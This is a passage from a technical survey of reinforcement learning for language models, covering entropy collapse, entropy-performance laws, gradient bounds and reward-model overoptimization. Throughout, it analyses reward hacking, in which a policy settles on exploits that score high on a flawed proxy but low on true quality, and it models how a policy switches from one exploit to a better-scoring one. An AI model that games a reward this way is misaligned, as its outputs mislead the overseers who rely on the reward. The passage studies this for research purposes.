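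Entropy also depends on the training data. Jin and colleagues found that it ended lower when the model trained on fewer problems, and usually lower still when those problems were similar to one another. A long run that repeats a small set of prompts is therefore especially likely to collapse. Even so, a model trained on 616 problems performed about as well on tests as one trained on the full collection.

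### The entropy–performance law

Cui and colleagues proposed that a policy's accuracy follows directly from its entropy. They trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and coding problems whose answers could be checked automatically. They used the algorithms GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME, by default without a KL penalty.

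In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the models lost most of their entropy and gained most of their accuracy early in training. On average, the first 200 steps accounted for 73 per cent of the entropy loss and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy. By step 800, both figures were above 90 per cent.

The law that they fitted to these runs is

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems, $H$ is average token entropy on the training prompts, and $a$ and $b$ are positive coefficients. As entropy falls, accuracy rises, and at $H = 0$ it reaches a ceiling of $b - a$. Each further drop in entropy brings a smaller gain: going from 1 nat to 0.5 adds $1.07a$ to accuracy, and going from 0.5 to zero adds $0.65a$.

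For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues estimated $a$ and $b$ from the first 36 training steps and predicted performance over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME gave the same fitted curve for Qwen2.5-7B, but the coefficients changed smoothly with model size and depended on the training data. They conclude that the policy trades entropy for performance and stops improving when its entropy runs out.

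The formula guarantees a ceiling, because entropy cannot be negative and the formula is finite at zero. By contrast, none of the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward could level off. The successful predictions are better evidence than the ceiling itself, because they show that accuracy in these runs flattened about where the early data implied. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also reports a separate experiment in which GRPO lost most of its entropy by about step 175 and its test score levelled off at around the same point.

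Entropy may fall because much of the early improvement comes from the policy settling on the answer it already gave most often. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the correct answer is the policy's most likely answer, with probability 0.6. On the other 40, the correct answer has probability 0.2 and some wrong answer is the most likely. Average accuracy is 44 per cent. If the policy then always gave its most likely answer, accuracy would rise to 60 per cent and stop there, with answer entropy at zero. Real training can exceed 60 per cent because it sometimes samples and rewards correct answers that are not the most likely ones.

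This would also explain why models performed better when Agarwal and colleagues trained them explicitly to minimize entropy, an otherwise puzzling result that *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* concludes that minimizing entropy alone is not enough to improve performance.

### Why the law does not contradict rising proxy reward

In Gao and colleagues' runs, proxy reward kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, with no sign of a ceiling. The entropy law has reward levelling off. The two results concern different measurements:

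| | Gao and colleagues' proxy-reward curve | Cui and colleagues' entropy law |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Following written instructions | Mathematics and coding problems |
| Reward plotted | Score from the learned reward model used in training | Accuracy on held-out problems, checked automatically |
| Horizontal axis | $d$, which has no upper limit | Average token entropy, which cannot fall below zero |
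| Shape | Keeps rising over the measured range | Reaches $b - a$ at zero entropy |

Accuracy levelled off far below 100 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, averaged 38.6 per cent across seven mathematics benchmarks after ordinary GRPO training. Accuracy has an upper limit, which a reward model's score need not have, but that limit alone does not explain the plateaus.

The difference between the axes matters more. Early in a run, $d$ grows while entropy falls, so a reward can rise with $d$ and also follow the entropy law. The two could conflict only once entropy is close to zero. If $d$ then stopped growing, both curves would end there, but if $d$ kept growing and proxy reward rose with it, reward would be changing at almost constant entropy, which would contradict the entropy law. Telling these cases apart requires a run that records $d$, entropy and proxy reward together.

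Cui and colleagues consider their law consistent with Gao and colleagues' work for two reasons. The first is that an automatic check removes the gap between the proxy and the true goal. They chose mathematics and coding, which can be checked this way, to avoid reward hacking. But without that gap there is no overoptimization to observe, so the law does not directly describe gold reward under a flawed proxy.

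Their second reason is that KL divergence and entropy are similar, which is only partly true. KL divergence equals the average of $-\log \pi_0(y)$ over the current policy's responses, minus response entropy, where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. It therefore rises by about as much as entropy falls only while that average stays about constant.

The law could not describe overoptimization even with different coefficients. If gold reward rises and then falls while entropy declines throughout, the policy has the same gold reward at two different levels of entropy, but with $a$ positive the formula gives a higher reward at the lower level. Entropy alone does not determine gold reward, since a policy that always gives the correct answer and a policy that always gives the same wrong answer both have zero entropy. The law summarizes the path that training took when the reward was reliable, and a policy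 trained on an unreliable reward could reach zero entropy with very low gold reward.

### How general the law is

Cui and colleagues caution that the pattern may not be universal, since entropy had behaved differently in experiments with other models or with responses the policy did not generate. Their fit also applies only to runs without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

Jin and colleagues measured how accuracy varied with entropy on each benchmark, using models trained only on mathematics. If accuracy rose whenever entropy fell, the rank correlation between the two would be −1. It was −0.89 for LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and ranged from −0.15 to 0.42 for the five mathematics benchmarks. For a test of instruction following it was 0.63, so higher entropy went with better results there. These figures need some caution, because small fluctuations can determine the ranks once accuracy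 and entropy have levelled off, which weakens the correlation. Still, the differences between benchmarks are too large for one law to cover them all.

They also ran an experiment in which an adjustable entropy bonus kept entropy near its starting value. After an initial dip, entropy recovered and then fluctuated around the target, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept improving and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. Cui and colleagues excluded such interventions, so this is not a strict counterexample. It shows, however, that a policy can improve without losing entropy, so reaching a given accuracy does not require a fixed loss of entropy.

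Jin and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was calibrated before reinforcement learning, here meaning that it gave correct responses higher probability than incorrect ones. After GRPO training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller. The effect was stronger in a run that deliberately pushed entropy down and weaker in runs with an entropy bonus.

This may help explain why the covariance shrinks during training. As the gap narrows, a response's probability becomes a weaker predictor of whether it will receive a reward, and the downward pressure on entropy should weaken. With a flawed proxy, however, the covariance depends on whether the policy's likely responses receive high proxy reward, regardless of their true quality. If the policy's most likely response is an exploit that the reward model scores highly, training lowers entropy just as it would if the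 response were correct.

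## Whether low entropy stops the policy from moving

A policy that only ever gave one response to each prompt would get no further training signal, and its KL distance would stay constant. A softmax policy can only approach this state, because it gives every response a nonzero probability. The policy usually moves very slowly near this state, but it can move quite fast.

### The gradient bound

The best theoretical support for a freeze is a bound in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*. It applies to a tabular softmax policy, meaning one with a separate, freely adjustable logit for every token in every context:

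$$\|\nabla V\| \le 2H(\pi)$$

Here $V$ is the expected proxy reward, $\|\nabla V\|$ is the length of its gradient with respect to the logits, and $H(\pi)$ is response entropy.

The bound has a short proof if the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Take a single token choice. The derivative of expected reward with respect to the logit of token $a$ is $\pi_a A_a$. The advantage $A_a$ is the difference between the token's expected reward and an average that includes the token itself with weight $\pi_a$, so its size is at most $1 - \pi_a$. Therefore

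$$\sum_a |\pi_a A_a| \;\le\; \sum_a \pi_a (1-\pi_a) \;\le\; -\sum_a \pi_a \log \pi_a$$

The middle expression is the probability that two independent draws from the policy differ, and the last step uses $1 - x \le -\log x$. A vector's length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its components, so token entropy bounds the gradient for this one choice. For a whole response, we sum the bounds over contexts, weighting each by the probability that the policy reaches that context, and the right-hand side becomes response entropy.

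This argument gives the bound without the factor of 2, which enters the published proof through its use of the matrix of softmax derivatives. The published proof also omits a factor for the size of the advantages. This doesn't matter for total rewards between 0 and 1, but a reward on a scale from 0 to 10 makes the bound ten times looser.

So if response entropy goes to zero, the gradient does too. But the gradient can be small while the policy is still far from the highest possible proxy reward. According to the same paper, the guarantee on how far the policy is from that maximum weakens as the best response becomes less likely. If the policy gives that response a one-in-a-million chance, its proxy reward can stall far below the maximum.

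The gradient can also be tiny while entropy is high. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three outputs that earn rewards of 5, 4 and 4. If the policy picks the best output 0.2 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, its entropy is 0.71 nats, but the norm of the gradient is only 0.0024. Training slows when nearly all of the policy's outputs earn the same reward, which can happen at low or high entropy.

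### KL distance at zero entropy

The surprisal of a response is the negative logarithm of its probability. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL distance gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y) - \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_0(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log\pi_0(y)\big] - H(\pi)$$

The expectation is the average surprisal of the policy's responses under the initial policy. A policy that always writes response $y$ therefore has a KL distance of $-\log \pi_0(y)$, which doesn't change while the policy keeps writing $y$.

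Since entropy cannot go below zero, a policy with a response entropy of 2 nats can add at most 2 nats to its KL distance by becoming more deterministic. Any further increase has to come from producing text that was less likely under the initial policy.

Suppose that responses are 200 tokens long and that the initial policy has an entropy of 0.3 nats per token, so a typical response has a surprisal of about 60 nats under that policy. Suppose also that training reduces the policy's entropy to zero, so that it always gives the same response. If that response is a typical one, KL distance stops at about 60 nats, and on the fitted curve with its peak at 25 nats, gold reward is 87 per cent of the peak gain. If the response is an exploit with an initial surprisal of 2 nats per token, KL distance reaches 400 nats, and gold reward is −1.55 times the peak gain.

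Whether or not the policy freezes, KL distance cannot exceed the surprisal, under the initial policy, of the least likely response that the length limit allows. If the initial policy gives the least likely token a probability of $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion, this ceiling is 4,000 nats for 200 tokens. Gold reward therefore cannot fall without limit along the fitted curve. But at 4,000 nats the curve gives −19 times the peak gain, so the ceiling is too high to prevent a large loss.

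### The trap near a deterministic policy

Because the derivative $\pi_a A_a$ includes the factor $\pi_a$, the logit of an output that the policy almost never produces barely changes, however well that output would score. This slows the discovery of rare, high-scoring outputs.

Mei and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using three outputs with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In one run, the initial probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and the policy comes close to the best output within 100 steps. In the other, the first two probabilities are swapped. The policy first moves towards the output with reward 0.9 and needs more than 7,000 steps to leave it. Both runs use exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the delay.

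The same numbers can describe overoptimization if the output with reward 0.1 is an ordinary response, the output with reward 0.9 is exploit A, and the output with reward 1.0 is exploit B, which has a slightly higher proxy reward than A but a much lower gold reward. In the slow run, the policy moves from ordinary responses to A, stays there for thousands of steps, and then moves to B.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why the policy initially moves further into the trap. The remaining ordinary responses keep the average reward below that of A, which gives A a positive advantage. Because A is so likely, its logit rises at nearly the full rate, while B's low probability holds B back. With A dominant, B starts to gain on A only when the ratio of B's probability to that of ordinary responses reaches

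$$\frac{r_A - r_{\text{ord}}}{2\,(r_B - r_A)}$$

which is 4 in this example. A smaller lead for B raises the threshold. Mei and Osband also simulated rewards of 1, $1-\Delta$ and 0, with $\Delta$ between 0.5 and 0.01. Over that range the threshold goes from 0.5 to almost 50, and the escape time grew faster than $1/\Delta$.

Still, the trap is temporary when there is a single prompt with a fixed list of outputs. Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient steps then eventually reach the output with the highest reward from any starting point. After $t$ steps, the shortfall in reward is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the best output's lowest probability during training. If $c$ is 0.001, this bound guarantees nothing for the first million steps. But the result does rule out a permanent stop at A in this setting, as long as B has the higher proxy reward.

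Random noise in the reward would not speed up the escape. In *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual update multiplies the reward, minus a baseline, by the difference between the sampled output and the policy's probabilities. When the policy nearly always picks A, that difference is usually close to zero, so noise in A's reward barely changes the update. Both the average update and its variance vanish as the policy becomes deterministic. Garg and colleagues designed an estimator whose updates still vary near that point, so that a stuck policy drifts randomly until it finds something better.

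### A better-scoring exploit at one in a thousand

The escape time has a simple formula when only two outputs are left. Suppose the policy writes exploit A with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and exploit B with probability $\varepsilon$, and B's proxy reward is higher by $\Delta$. Let $p$ be B's current probability. Under exact gradient flow, the limit of many very small steps, B's logit rises at the rate $\Delta p(1-p)$ and A's falls at the same rate. The gap $g$ between them grows as

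$$\frac{dg}{dt} = 2\Delta\,p\,(1-p)$$

Integrating until the two exploits are equally likely gives

$$t = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\left[\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} + 2\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right] \approx \frac{1}{2\varepsilon\Delta}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the approximation gives 5,000 time units and the exact formula gives 5,064. One time unit is one step at a learning rate of 1, so the escape would take about 12,700 steps at Mei and colleagues' rate of 0.4. The table follows this policy, assuming that the initial policy wrote A 1 per cent of the time and B one time in a million.

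| Time | Probability of B | Entropy (nats) | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.008 | 4.6 |
| 4,523 | 1% | 0.056 | 4.6 |
| 4,998 | 10% | 0.325 | 5.2 |
| 5,064 | 50% | 0.693 | 8.5 |
| 5,130 | 90% | 0.325 | 12.6 |
| 5,605 | 99% | 0.056 | 13.7 |

For the first 4,500 time units, the policy appears to have stopped moving. Entropy is close to zero, KL distance is constant to one decimal place, and average gold reward barely changes, since the policy writes B at most 1 per cent of the time. Then B's share of outputs rises from 10 to 90 per cent in about 130 time units, and gold reward falls to B's level. Someone who stopped the run at time 4,500 could reasonably report that quality had levelled off.

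The plateau gets longer in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. If B starts with a probability of one in a million, the plateau lasts about 5 million time units, which is longer than any real run, so in practice the policy never leaves it. If B requires 20 unusual tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1 per cent, its probability is $10^{-40}$, and the policy will never find it this way.

A freeze that protects a policy from worse exploits would also slow down any attempt to train an existing exploit away. If A and B start out equally likely and A's reward is 0.1 higher, B's probability takes 5,064 time units to fall to 0.001. If the developers then corrected the reward so that B's was 0.1 higher, B would take another 5,064 time units to become as likely as A again. Garg and colleagues list sudden changes in the task among the situations in which policies get stuck like this.

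### The same case with groups of 16

In practice, training estimates gradients from sampled responses instead of computing them exactly. Suppose a GRPO policy writes A with probability 0.99, and every other output earns a different reward from A. The probability that all 16 responses in a group are A is $0.99^{16}$, so about 85 per cent of groups have zero reward variance.

A low-entropy policy can still receive a gradient signal. One set of experiments in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* used batches of 512 prompts with 16 responses each. If every prompt had an output with probability 0.99, about 76 of the 512 groups in a batch would still produce a gradient. At 0.999, about 8 groups would, and at 0.9999, fewer than one would on average.

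GRPO also magnifies rare discoveries. If 15 responses are A and one is B, the average reward lies $\Delta/16$ above A's and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}\,\Delta/16$. The advantage of B is therefore

$$\frac{15\Delta/16}{\sqrt{15}\,\Delta/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$$

and each A gets −0.26. The lead $\Delta$ cancels out, so its size makes no difference.

When B has a probability of 0.001, it appears in about one group in 63. Averaged over groups with and without B, the logit gap grows at the rate $2\sqrt{15}\,p$, compared with $0.2\,p$ for the exact gradient. The escape therefore takes roughly 130 time units instead of 5,000, which is about 39 times as fast. With a lead of 0.001, it would be almost 4,000 times as fast. Results on exact gradients greatly overstate how long GRPO would stay on an exploit once a better-scoring one starts to appear in its samples.

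The same normalization can also make it harder for the policy to move away from A. If a group has 15 As and one response that scores worse, that response gets an advantage of −3.9 and each A gets a small positive one, which pushes the policy towards A. Most departures from a well-scoring exploit probably score worse, so most of the remaining signal would make the policy more deterministic. Bad samples can also shrink the advantage of good ones. With the earlier rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a group of fourteen As, one B and one ordinary response gives B an advantage of only 0.73.

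These calculations treat A as a single output with a single score. That fits a reward based on the final answer, but with a learned reward model, the scores within a group will almost never all be equal unless the policy repeats A word for word.

### Long responses at low token entropy

The gradient bound uses the entropy of the whole response. In the earlier example of a 5,000-token response at 0.05 nats per token, that entropy is 250 nats, so the bound is 500. This does not constrain the gradient, because the gradient norm of a tabular policy never exceeds 0.5 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

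The limit of 0.5 comes from a second bound. Each component of the gradient is the probability of reaching a context and choosing a certain token there, multiplied by the token's advantage. Its square is at most that probability times the squared advantage. Summed over all contexts and tokens, this gives the expected total of the squared advantages along a response. Here an advantage is the change in expected reward when the policy picks the next token. These changes are uncorrelated and add up to the difference between the final reward and its average, so the total equals the variance of the reward. For a single prompt, therefore,

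$$\|\nabla V\| \le \text{standard deviation of the reward across responses}$$

and no reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation above 0.5. The entropy bound improves on this general limit only when response entropy is below 0.25 nats. For 5,000-token responses, that means an average token entropy below 0.00005 nats.

The two entropies are easy to confuse. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines policy entropy at a single token position and then quotes the gradient bound with almost the same symbol. Someone who put the logged value of 0.05 into the bound would get a limit of 0.1 instead of 500 and conclude that training had nearly stopped.

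For the freeze hypothesis, the standard-deviation bound is the more useful of the two. If every response ends in the same answer and the reward depends only on the answer, the reward's standard deviation is zero, so the gradient is zero and the policy freezes, even with 250 nats of entropy in the wording. But if one token in 5,000 is an even choice between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0, the standard deviation is at its maximum even though average token entropy is almost zero.

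There is also a bound for individual tokens. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, consider the change in the logits, $\Delta z$, after the policy samples one token and updates on it with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta z\|^2 = \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]\Big(1 - \sum_a \pi_a^2\Big) \le \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]\,\big(1 - e^{-H}\big)$$

At a token entropy $H$ of 0.05 nats, the last factor is 4.9 per cent. Its square root is 22 per cent, so a typical step could still be about a fifth as large as it would be at very high entropy. Fang and colleagues consider even this slowing a problem, and their training method strengthens the updates for confident tokens in successful responses.

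The formula separates the advantages from the probabilities, which is valid only if the size of the advantage is unrelated to which token the policy picked. That is reasonable for the many tokens that have no effect on the reward, but it fails where a rare token determines the reward, as one would at the start of a sudden change of exploit. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the rare one earns more, and the advantages are normalized to a variance of 1. The rare token then has an advantage of 9.9, and the expected squared step is $1.94\,\eta^2$, about 36 times the supposed limit.

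### Adam and shared weights

The bounds limit the gradient, but most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, and Adam's steps are not proportional to the gradient. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If all gradients shrink to a hundredth of their former size and stay there, the numerator and denominator eventually shrink by the same factor, and the steps return to their former size. A small gradient that keeps pointing the same way can therefore move the policy as fast as a large one. If the gradient is mostly sampling noise, Adam amplifies the noise too, and the policy drifts randomly.

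Adam's rescaling has a limit because it adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the denominator. In a model with 7 billion weights, a gradient of length 0.1 is about $10^{-6}$ per weight. If the length fell to 0.001, the typical value per weight would be near the constant, and shrinking the gradient further would make Adam's steps smaller.

Adam also responds strongly to a gradient that arrives after a long period without one. With its default settings, a single isolated gradient moves a weight by a total of about 30 times the learning rate, spread over the following steps, while a steady gradient moves it by one learning rate per step. So if GRPO produced only zero-variance groups for a long time and then sampled a better exploit, that one sample could move the policy's weights as much as 30 ordinary steps would.

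Shared weights are a bigger departure from the tabular theory. A network also gets no gradient if rewards tie within every group for every prompt. But as long as some prompts produce a gradient, their updates also change the responses to prompts where the policy has already collapsed. The low probability of B on a collapsed prompt does not slow these changes in the same way.

Suppose that updates on other prompts raise B's logit relative to A's by 0.01 per step. If B starts with a probability of 0.001, it becomes as likely as A after about 690 steps. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about 1,380 steps, compared with 5 million time units for a prompt that trains alone under exact gradient flow. The waiting time now grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, so a very low starting probability protects much less against an exploit that works on many kinds of prompt.

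This influence can override the reward on the affected prompt. Mei and Osband describe two equally common situations in which a single shared parameter sets the probability of the same action. The action has a reward of 10 in the first and −100 in the second, while the alternative has a reward of 0 in both. Ordinary policy gradient drives the action's probability to zero in both, even though the action is the better choice in the first.

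Neither Adam nor shared weights removes the trap completely. Mei and Osband trained a small network to name the digit in an image, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They first trained it to give one wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it with reinforcement learning for 10,000 steps using Adam. Over 100 runs at each setting, the final error rate under ordinary policy gradient was higher the longer the network had been trained on the wrong digit. The network had only two hidden layers of 100 units and ten possible outputs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a language model, but the result shows that slow escape is not limited to tabular policies.

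### When a freeze follows from the theory

The policy freezes permanently only if it never again samples a response that earns a different reward, on any prompt. A longer run is less likely to meet this condition. A run of 10,000 steps with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt contains 82 million responses. An exploit with a probability of one in a billion per response would have an 8 per cent chance of appearing at least once, while one with a probability of one in a million would appear about 80 times.

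The condition is easiest to meet when the reward is agreement with the majority vote. If A is the answer in 99 per cent of responses, a lone B does not match the majority, so it scores lower than A and GRPO makes it less likely. B would be rewarded only if it won the vote. With two possible answers and 16 samples, that requires at least nine Bs, which has about a one in $10^{14}$ chance of happening. No wrong answer can have a lead over the dominant one, so the two-exploit calculation with its second fall does not apply. Once the policy has settled on one answer to each prompt, the theory predicts a lasting freeze.

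With a learned reward model, the theory suggests that the policy moves slowly rather than stopping. The policy could almost certainly produce some text that scores slightly higher than its current most likely output. How long any plateau lasts depends on how often such a text is sampled and how much training on other prompts raises its probability. An exploit that is extremely rare on every prompt may never take over, but one that already appears occasionally could do so quickly, especially under GRPO.

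KL distance can keep growing at near-zero response entropy if the policy moves through a series of exploits, each less likely under the initial policy than the one before. Every tenfold drop in this likelihood adds 2.3 nats to the KL distance. Entropy would stay close to zero most of the time and rise briefly at each change of exploit, as in the table above, while KL distance would increase in steps.

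With long responses, KL distance can grow smoothly while token entropy stays constant, so a log that records only entropy would not show the growth. If 5,000-token responses have a constant token entropy of 0.05 nats and their average surprisal under the initial policy rises from 0.1 to 0.3 nats per token, KL distance rises from 250 to 1,250 nats.

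## Other reasons a gold-reward curve can level off

A flat gold-reward curve does not prove that the policy has stopped changing. A KL penalty can also make gold reward level off, as can a reward model trained on too few comparisons or a reward scale with a floor or a ceiling. Improvement also tends to stop even when the reward is correct, for reasons researchers only partly understand. In some of these cases the policy is still changing, so gold reward could start to fall again.

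### A KL penalty

RLHF runs often subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the KL distance from the reward. The best policy under this penalized objective lies at a finite distance from the initial policy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a response that scores 0.5 higher than another becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely relative to it as it was at the start. Once training reaches this distribution, the average update is zero, so KL distance and gold reward both level off.

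We can roughly estimate where this happens. Proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to $d$ in Gao and colleagues' runs. If it equals $cd$, the penalized objective is $cd - \lambda d^2$, which is highest at $d = c/(2\lambda)$, so halving the penalty doubles $d$ and quadruples the KL distance. If $c$ is 0.5 in the earlier hypothetical run, where gold reward peaks at 25 nats, then gold reward ends flat with a penalty of 0.05, 0.025 or 0.0125, but at different levels. A penalty of 0.05 stops the policy exactly at the peak. With 0.025 it stops at 100 nats and keeps 61 per cent of the peak gain, and with 0.0125 it stops at 400 nats, far below its starting quality.

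Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalties with a policy and a reward model, each with 1.2 billion parameters. Under the stronger penalties, KL distance converged and gold reward leveled off as if they had stopped the run early. The penalized policies earned more proxy reward at a given KL distance but no measurable extra gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the hyperparameters. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

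A KL penalty works against entropy collapse. Response entropy enters KL distance with a minus sign, so the penalty includes an entropy bonus of $\lambda H$. The policy usually stays somewhat random, and its responses keep earning different rewards. The policy stops changing because the gradients of the proxy reward and the penalty cancel. It would start changing again as soon as the penalty was removed, whereas a policy frozen by entropy collapse would not.

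### Too little preference data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive a limit on gold reward from the amount of preference data. Their model has a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Annotators compare $M$ pairs of responses, and the policy uses these comparisons to pick a suitable response. If its KL distance from a policy that ignores the rewards is at most $K$, its average gain in gold reward satisfies

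$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, a policy that ignores the rewards earns $\mu$ on average, and moving $K$ nats away from it can raise the average of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the other responses, so those are worth $\mu$ on average however the policy chooses among them. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, which gives an expected gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

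More data raises this ceiling very slowly. If $p$ is 0.01, the ceiling is $2.3\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $4.2\sigma$ with 300,000. In the second case, KL distance beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise the ceiling further.

Gold reward can still fall under an upper bound, and the paper warns that a KL budget that grows faster than $\log(pM)$ risks overoptimization. In the model, whether gold reward falls depends on how the proxy scores responses that no annotator compared. If the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the comparisons, average proxy reward equals average gold reward for every policy, an identity that the paper uses in its lower-bound proof. Optimizing this proxy therefore cannot lower gold reward, which levels off once the policy has found the response with the highest estimate.

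If the proxy instead overrates unfamiliar responses, the policy moves to them and average gold reward drops to $\mu$, its starting value. It cannot drop further this way, because the gold rewards of those responses are still draws with mean $\mu$. This floor depends on the assumption that the rewards are independent. Real text far from anything the initial policy writes, such as a string of repeated rare tokens, is usually much worse than average.

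Aouad and his co-authors tested the data part of the law by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached by optimizing against each proxy. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noise-free, and about 95 to 96 per cent when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation compared with 99.2 per cent for $\sqrt{\log M}$.

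These fits describe how high gold reward gets, not what happens after the peak. Best-of-n sampling and policy tilting both choose among the same 8,192 responses, so best-of-n reaches 8 nats and tilting reaches at most 9. The paper leaves policy training to future work.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, including in RL runs with a 12-million-parameter reward model. More comparisons gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four passes over the same comparisons left gold reward unchanged, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The reward models were therefore limited by too little data rather than too little training. However, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not change with the amount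 of data in any simple way, so these runs do not predict a plateau either.

### Scales with a floor or a ceiling

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a decline measured in accuracy has to flatten eventually. If a policy starts at 50 per cent and loses a tenth of its remaining correct answers every 1,000 steps, its accuracy is 17 per cent after 10,000 steps and 0.7 per cent after 40,000. Over the last 1,000 steps it falls by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the plot looks flat even though the policy is still losing correct answers at the same relative rate.

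The floor can also lie above zero. If the exploit is to choose option A on every four-option question, accuracy settles near 25 per cent. The log-probability of the correct answer is a better measure in such cases because it can keep falling long after accuracy has stopped falling.

A ceiling on the proxy reward instead removes the training signal. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) explains that GRPO training stalls on problems the policy nearly always solves because almost all of their groups have zero reward variance.

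A policy can earn the maximum reward on every response while its entropy is high. For example, a faulty grader might accept any response that contains a certain phrase. Once the policy always includes the phrase, its responses can still vary a great deal, but they all earn the same reward. Training then doesn't favor any of them, and gold reward stays where it was at that point. A learned reward model has no such maximum in practice, so this explanation mainly applies to automatic checks and votes.

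An experiment in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) shows that making the advantages nonzero is not enough to restart learning. The experiment added $k$ artificial responses with zero reward to groups in which all $G$ real responses were correct. Each real response then gets an advantage of $\sqrt{k/G}$, or 0.35 for one artificial response added to eight real ones. Since this advantage is the same for all the real responses, the update only makes whatever the policy sampled more likely. Qwen3-4B averaged 36.6, 32.9 and 35.9 across eight test scores with one, two and three artificial responses, all worse than with standard GRPO.

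Training close to the ceiling is also risky because small errors in the automatic checker can dominate the remaining signal, according to *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). For example, suppose a policy always solves 990 of 1,000 problems and the answer key is wrong for the other 10. Only those 10 can still produce unequal rewards, so all further training pushes the policy towards wrong answers. Proxy reward would look almost flat while gold reward slowly declined.

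### Saturation with a correct reward

Runs can level off even when the reward measures the right thing. Cui and colleagues' entropy law describes one such plateau, but larger experiments suggest that entropy does not fully explain why runs level off.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on runs without a KL penalty, mostly on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems with 16 responses each. They fitted the results with a sigmoid in the amount of compute $C$:

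$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the initial pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645 for the pass rate, which levelled off near 0.65. By that fit, the policy had made 93 per cent of its eventual gain by the halfway point and 98 per cent by the end. The learning rate was constant after a short warm-up, so a shrinking learning rate cannot explain the plateau.

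As with Gao and colleagues' formulas, the choice of formula largely determines the shape of the tail, because a rising sigmoid always has a ceiling and never turns down. A power law fitted to the same stretch of the run predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0. The evidence for the sigmoid is that it predicted results successfully over twice the range of compute used to fit it.

The ceiling varied with the model and the training setup. In early tests, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, although the change mattered little in their finished method. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, as did allowing longer responses. With a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, the ceiling was 0.710. Repeated runs suggest an error of about 0.02 on each of these figures.

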